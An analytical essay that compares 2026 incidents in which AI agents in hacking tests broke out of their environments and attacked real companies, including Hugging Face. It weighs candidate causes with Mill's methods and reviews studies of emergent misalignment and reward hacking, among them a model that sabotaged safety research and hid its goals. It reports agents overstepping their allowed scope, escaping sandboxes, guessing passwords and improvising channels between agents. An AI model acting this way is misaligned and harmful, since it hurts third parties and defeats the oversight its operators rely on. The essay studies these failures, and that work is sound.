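The four companies are also not independent cases. The News quotes a spokesperson for Irregular calling Meta's incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) likewise attributes Google's case to human error in setting up the test. These incidents amount to one case with several victims when the question is how the agents got online. Why each model attacked once it was online has to be judged separately,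 but only the reasoning of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models has been examined in any detail.

### The incidents side by side

The table compares the best-documented incidents on seven conditions proposed as causes. The last column covers AISI runs in which nothing went wrong. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol together had 78 runs, of which ten included an unsanctioned action and 68 were uneventful.

| Candidate cause | OpenAI, Hugging Face | Anthropic, four incidents | AISI, ten runs | Meta, Google and OpenAI's second incident | AISI, 68 uneventful runs |
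|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet | No, agents broke out | Yes, by mistake | Yes, on purpose | Yes, by mistake | Yes, on purpose |
| Safeguards off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| No live monitoring built for the test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| No solution within scope | Often | In at least two | In some runs, the prompt implied this | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unclear limits in the prompt | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Probably |
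| Contact between agents | Yes | No | Yes, in some runs | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rewarded shortcuts in training | Yes | Suspected | Suspected for Mythos 5 | Unknown | Same models |

Several of the table's one-word entries are less certain than they look. OpenAI had network alerts and chain-of-thought monitoring, though the chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on internal coding agents. Anderson writes that the company had disabled monitoring on purpose. None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems were in scope. AISI hadn't told its agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone.

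The "no" for contact in Anthropic's incidents means that the models didn't coordinate with other agents. But while attacking the real company's website, Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. All four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same site, so another of those runs may have created the accounts.

In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questions how Meta authorises reduced safeguards during tests. The question implies that Meta had reduced them but isn't evidence that it had, so Meta's cell stays unknown. Most of that column is blank for a similar reason. The incidents that make the cluster look industry-wide have the least published detail.

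### Mill's methods

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out methods for finding causes by comparing cases. By the method of agreement, if several cases of an effect have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is the cause. By the method of difference, if a case with the effect and a case without it are alike in all but one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause or a necessary part of it. When guests fall ill after a banquet, a doctor uses the method of agreement by asking what all the sick guests ate, and the method of difference by comparing a sick guest with a healthy one who ate the same meal except for the oysters.

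Applying the method of agreement to the three well-documented columns rules out open internet access as a shared cause, because OpenAI's agents didn't have it. It also rules out contact between agents, which Anthropic's incidents lacked, and the absence of a legitimate solution, because some AISI agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the task. Switched-off safeguards and missing live monitoring remain possible shared causes. Unclear prompts and rewarded shortcuts can't be assessed until someone fills in the missing cells.

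One would expect to find the two remaining circumstances even if they explained nothing. Testers routinely switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, and until this summer they rarely built monitors for a particular test. Every incident in the table comes from a hacking test, so anything standard in hacking tests will appear in every column, and also in the many tests where nothing happened. Mill's condition that the cases share only one circumstance is far from met.

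Ruling out a factor because it is missing from some of the incidents can also be a mistake. The method of agreement assumes that an effect has the same cause each time, but Mill recognised that different causes can produce the same effect. A cause may therefore be shared by only some of the incidents in a cluster. An open connection was plainly a cause of the incidents in Irregular's tests, even though OpenAI's agents had no such connection and had to find their own way out.

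Comparing the ten AISI runs that went wrong with the 68 that didn't is a rough use of the method of difference. In all 78 runs with the two models, the internet was open, the filters were off and no purpose-built monitor was running, so these conditions can't explain why the outcomes differed. The remaining possible explanations include the faulty prompt that some agents received, the material that earlier agents had left on GitHub, the difference between the two models, and luck.

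AISI could learn more by counting how many of the 68 runs had the faulty prompt. Suppose 8 of the 10 bad runs had it, and 7 of the others. Then agents overstepped in 8 of the 15 runs with the faulty prompt, compared with 2 of the 53 without it, and the prompt would be a likely cause. If instead half of the bad runs and half of the others had it, the prompt would explain almost none of the difference.

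Luck matters because two identical runs can end differently, and Mill's methods work best for causes that always produce their effects. The open connection contributed to all ten AISI cases, but it doesn't distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones.

Switched-off safeguards are harder to judge as a shared cause. Anthropic later ran its classifiers for hacking on the three incidents it had studied in depth, and they would have blocked all three. But the classifiers reacted within roughly the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) of the instructions, probably because the text announced a hacking exercise. They would therefore have stopped the tests before the incidents happened, along with thousands of harmless runs.

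Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an automatic mode in which a classifier judges each action before the agent carries it out. The classifier would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's attack looked too much like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier had instructions not to block. The lack of this safeguard is therefore a plausible shared cause of the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents, but a doubtful cause of the third.

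Missing monitoring explains how long the incidents lasted better than why they began. AISI's agents started overstepping on July 25, and general security monitoring caught them on July 28. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on July 8, and on July 19 the company detected the activity that led it to discover the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic took months to find its incidents. A monitor that only raises an alarm can shorten an incident, but the agent has usually overstepped by the time anyone reads the alarm. Only a monitor that blocks actions before they happen could have prevented the first violation, so Martin's common failure explains the damage better than the behaviour.

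### Common origin or similar pressures

Two companies' models can behave alike because something from one source passed into both, or because the companies trained them separately in similar ways. Some map publishers have drawn a street that doesn't exist, so that its appearance on a rival's map would reveal copying. A real street on both maps doesn't show copying, because both publishers could have surveyed it independently.

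Most of what the models did this summer is weak evidence of a common origin, because any competent attacker would try the same things. According to a press report that Willison quotes, Gemini guessed passwords in one of its break-ins and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Anthropic's models also exploited weak passwords, and OpenAI's agents used exposed tokens. The website that shared its name with a fictional target was a more distinctive detail, but it was evidence only of a common exercise. If another company's model had developed the same fondness for goblins as OpenAI's, that would be much better evidence of a common origin in training.

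Models from different companies could share a cause of failure in several ways. Developers train on much of the same public text, which increasingly includes accounts of AI misbehaviour. Anderson expects the Hugging Face attack to appear in future training data. Two companies could also buy faulty training tasks from the same supplier, as several bought tests from Irregular.

Another route is distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning*, published in 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second model on the lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent afterwards. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base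 models. Hidden traits can therefore pass more easily between related models at one company than between models from different companies, although distillation can still pass on habits that are visible in the text.

The companies' own accounts better support the explanation that their models faced similar pressures in training. OpenAI says that faults in its systems and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended, and it found agents earning rewards by working around the obstacles. Mythos 5 invented data, guessed passwords and bypassed logins on Anthropic's faulty mock websites. Nothing suggests that the two companies used the same broken tasks, but both train on so many tasks that some are bound to be broken, and a model that finds a way around a broken task may be rewarded for it.

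Cooperation between agents may be another example. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this led them to improvise channels when the tool wasn't available. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models to cooperate in a similar way, which could help explain why Mythos 5 left offers of collaboration on GitHub. He notes that nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed this.

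The distinction affects what a repair can do. If one supplier had sold the broken tasks to both companies, fixing them once would help both. But if each company made its own, fixing OpenAI's tasks would not help Anthropic's models. On the interventionist account, the failures would then have the same kind of cause but not a shared one. They might still share an earlier cause, such as customers' demand for agents that always finish the job, but removing that demand would be far harder than repairing the tasks.

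### Errors that models have in common

Researchers have measured how often different companies' models make the same mistakes, though mainly on exam questions. In 2025, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one widely used set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time.

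Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common. But the errors of the larger and more accurate models were also highly correlated, even across companies and architectures. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* concludes that agreement between several AI reviewers may only mean that they share a blind spot. Using a second reviewer from another company therefore helps less than one would hope.

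A match rate of 60 percent doesn't require any common origin in the models, however. Some wrong answers are simply more tempting. Suppose that on every question one wrong option attracts 75 percent of those who get it wrong, and the other two attract 12.5 percent each. Two models with nothing else in common would then match

0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59 percent

of the time. Mistakes in the official answers could have a similar effect. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong, and such cases make up a larger share of an accurate model's few errors.

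Later in 2025, Jiang, Chai and colleagues avoided both problems in *Artificial Hivemind* by asking questions with no right answer. They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The replies formed two main groups, a large one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. No exam question was leading the models towards a particular mistake. Two obvious explanations are shared training text and training that rewards safe, pleasing answers.

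These studies concern what models write, but an agent's decision to attack someone may depend on other things. In AISI's simulated challenges, the spread among Anthropic's own models, from Mythos 5 to Opus 5.5, was wider than the gap between Anthropic's worst model and OpenAI's. Shared training text may give every model the same ideas about how to attack, but something else, probably the later stages of training, strongly affects how readily a model acts on them.

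### One change in training, many kinds of failure

Several experiments have shown that a narrow change in training can alter a model's behaviour in situations that look unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without disclosing them. When they then asked the model eight selected questions about other subjects, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

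Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the effect depended on the assistant seeming to harm someone who trusted it, not on the security holes alone. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. Its broader misalignment also appeared only with that phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

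The same effect appears in models from companies other than OpenAI. Betley and colleagues' expanded version, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in models from Alibaba, Meta and Google by training them on bad medical, financial and sporting advice instead of insecure code. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. This is good evidence that similar training can make different companies' models fail in similar ways without anything passing between them.

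In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the mechanism. They trained models on wrong answers in several fields, including health and car repair. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to see what had changed. The feature that stood out was most active, in ordinary text, on the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it improved a misaligned model's answers. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples was enough to realign it.

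Here one internal feature connects failures that came from different training data and appeared in different subjects. The researchers changed the feature directly, which gives much stronger evidence of a common mechanism than similar transcripts would. Investigators could apply the same method to the models behind the summer's incidents. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, by contrast, relies largely on what the agents wrote.

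Betley's and OpenAI's experiments mostly used data that researchers had made bad on purpose. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to real training in November 2025, with *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit early so that it reports success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training where these cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its behavior also got worse in ways nobody had trained.

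When Anthropic asked the model to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in about half of its responses, hiding its aims by appearing well behaved. Standard safety training on conversations then made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in some agent tasks.

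That last result matters for the summer's incidents. A model can be broadly altered and still behave well in the conversations its safety training covered, so good conduct in chat is weak evidence about what the model will do as an agent. Anthropic found no evidence that its models in the break-ins had goals beyond their assigned tasks, and thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. This is weaker evidence against broad misalignment of the kind the experiments produced than it first seems.

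MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that when they told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated on more than 99 percent of tasks, but its other misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. This resembles the computer security class in Betley's experiment. Two companies could therefore reward the same number of shortcuts in training and end up with very different models, depending on how their prompts presented the shortcuts. Showing that both companies rewarded shortcuts, which is the aim of the last row of the table, doesn't establish that the shortcuts had the same effect.

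Anthropic says its 2026 follow-up, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, shows that habits learned from flawed training tasks can generalise to serious misalignment. The company's simulation of the Hugging Face break-in is the most direct link to a real incident, because the only version of Opus 4.8 that attacked was the one researchers had trained to reward hack.

The experiments show that one mechanism can produce varied failures, but not that it produced these. Mythos 5's results are hard to reconcile with using that mechanism to explain the whole cluster. It was the worst model in Anthropic's rebuilt hacking exercise but never attacked in the simulated Hugging Face case. If a single tendency to reward hack caused both kinds of incident, the worst model in one exercise should have shown at least some sign of it in the other.

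Anthropic could test this more directly by running the reward-hacking and ordinary versions of Opus 4.8 in the rebuilt hacking exercise. If the reward-hacking version caused severe harm much more often, that would suggest that rewarded shortcuts contribute to both kinds of failure, while similar rates would suggest that Mythos 5's conduct has a different source. Either result would apply only to Anthropic's models, so other developers would have to repeat the comparison on theirs.
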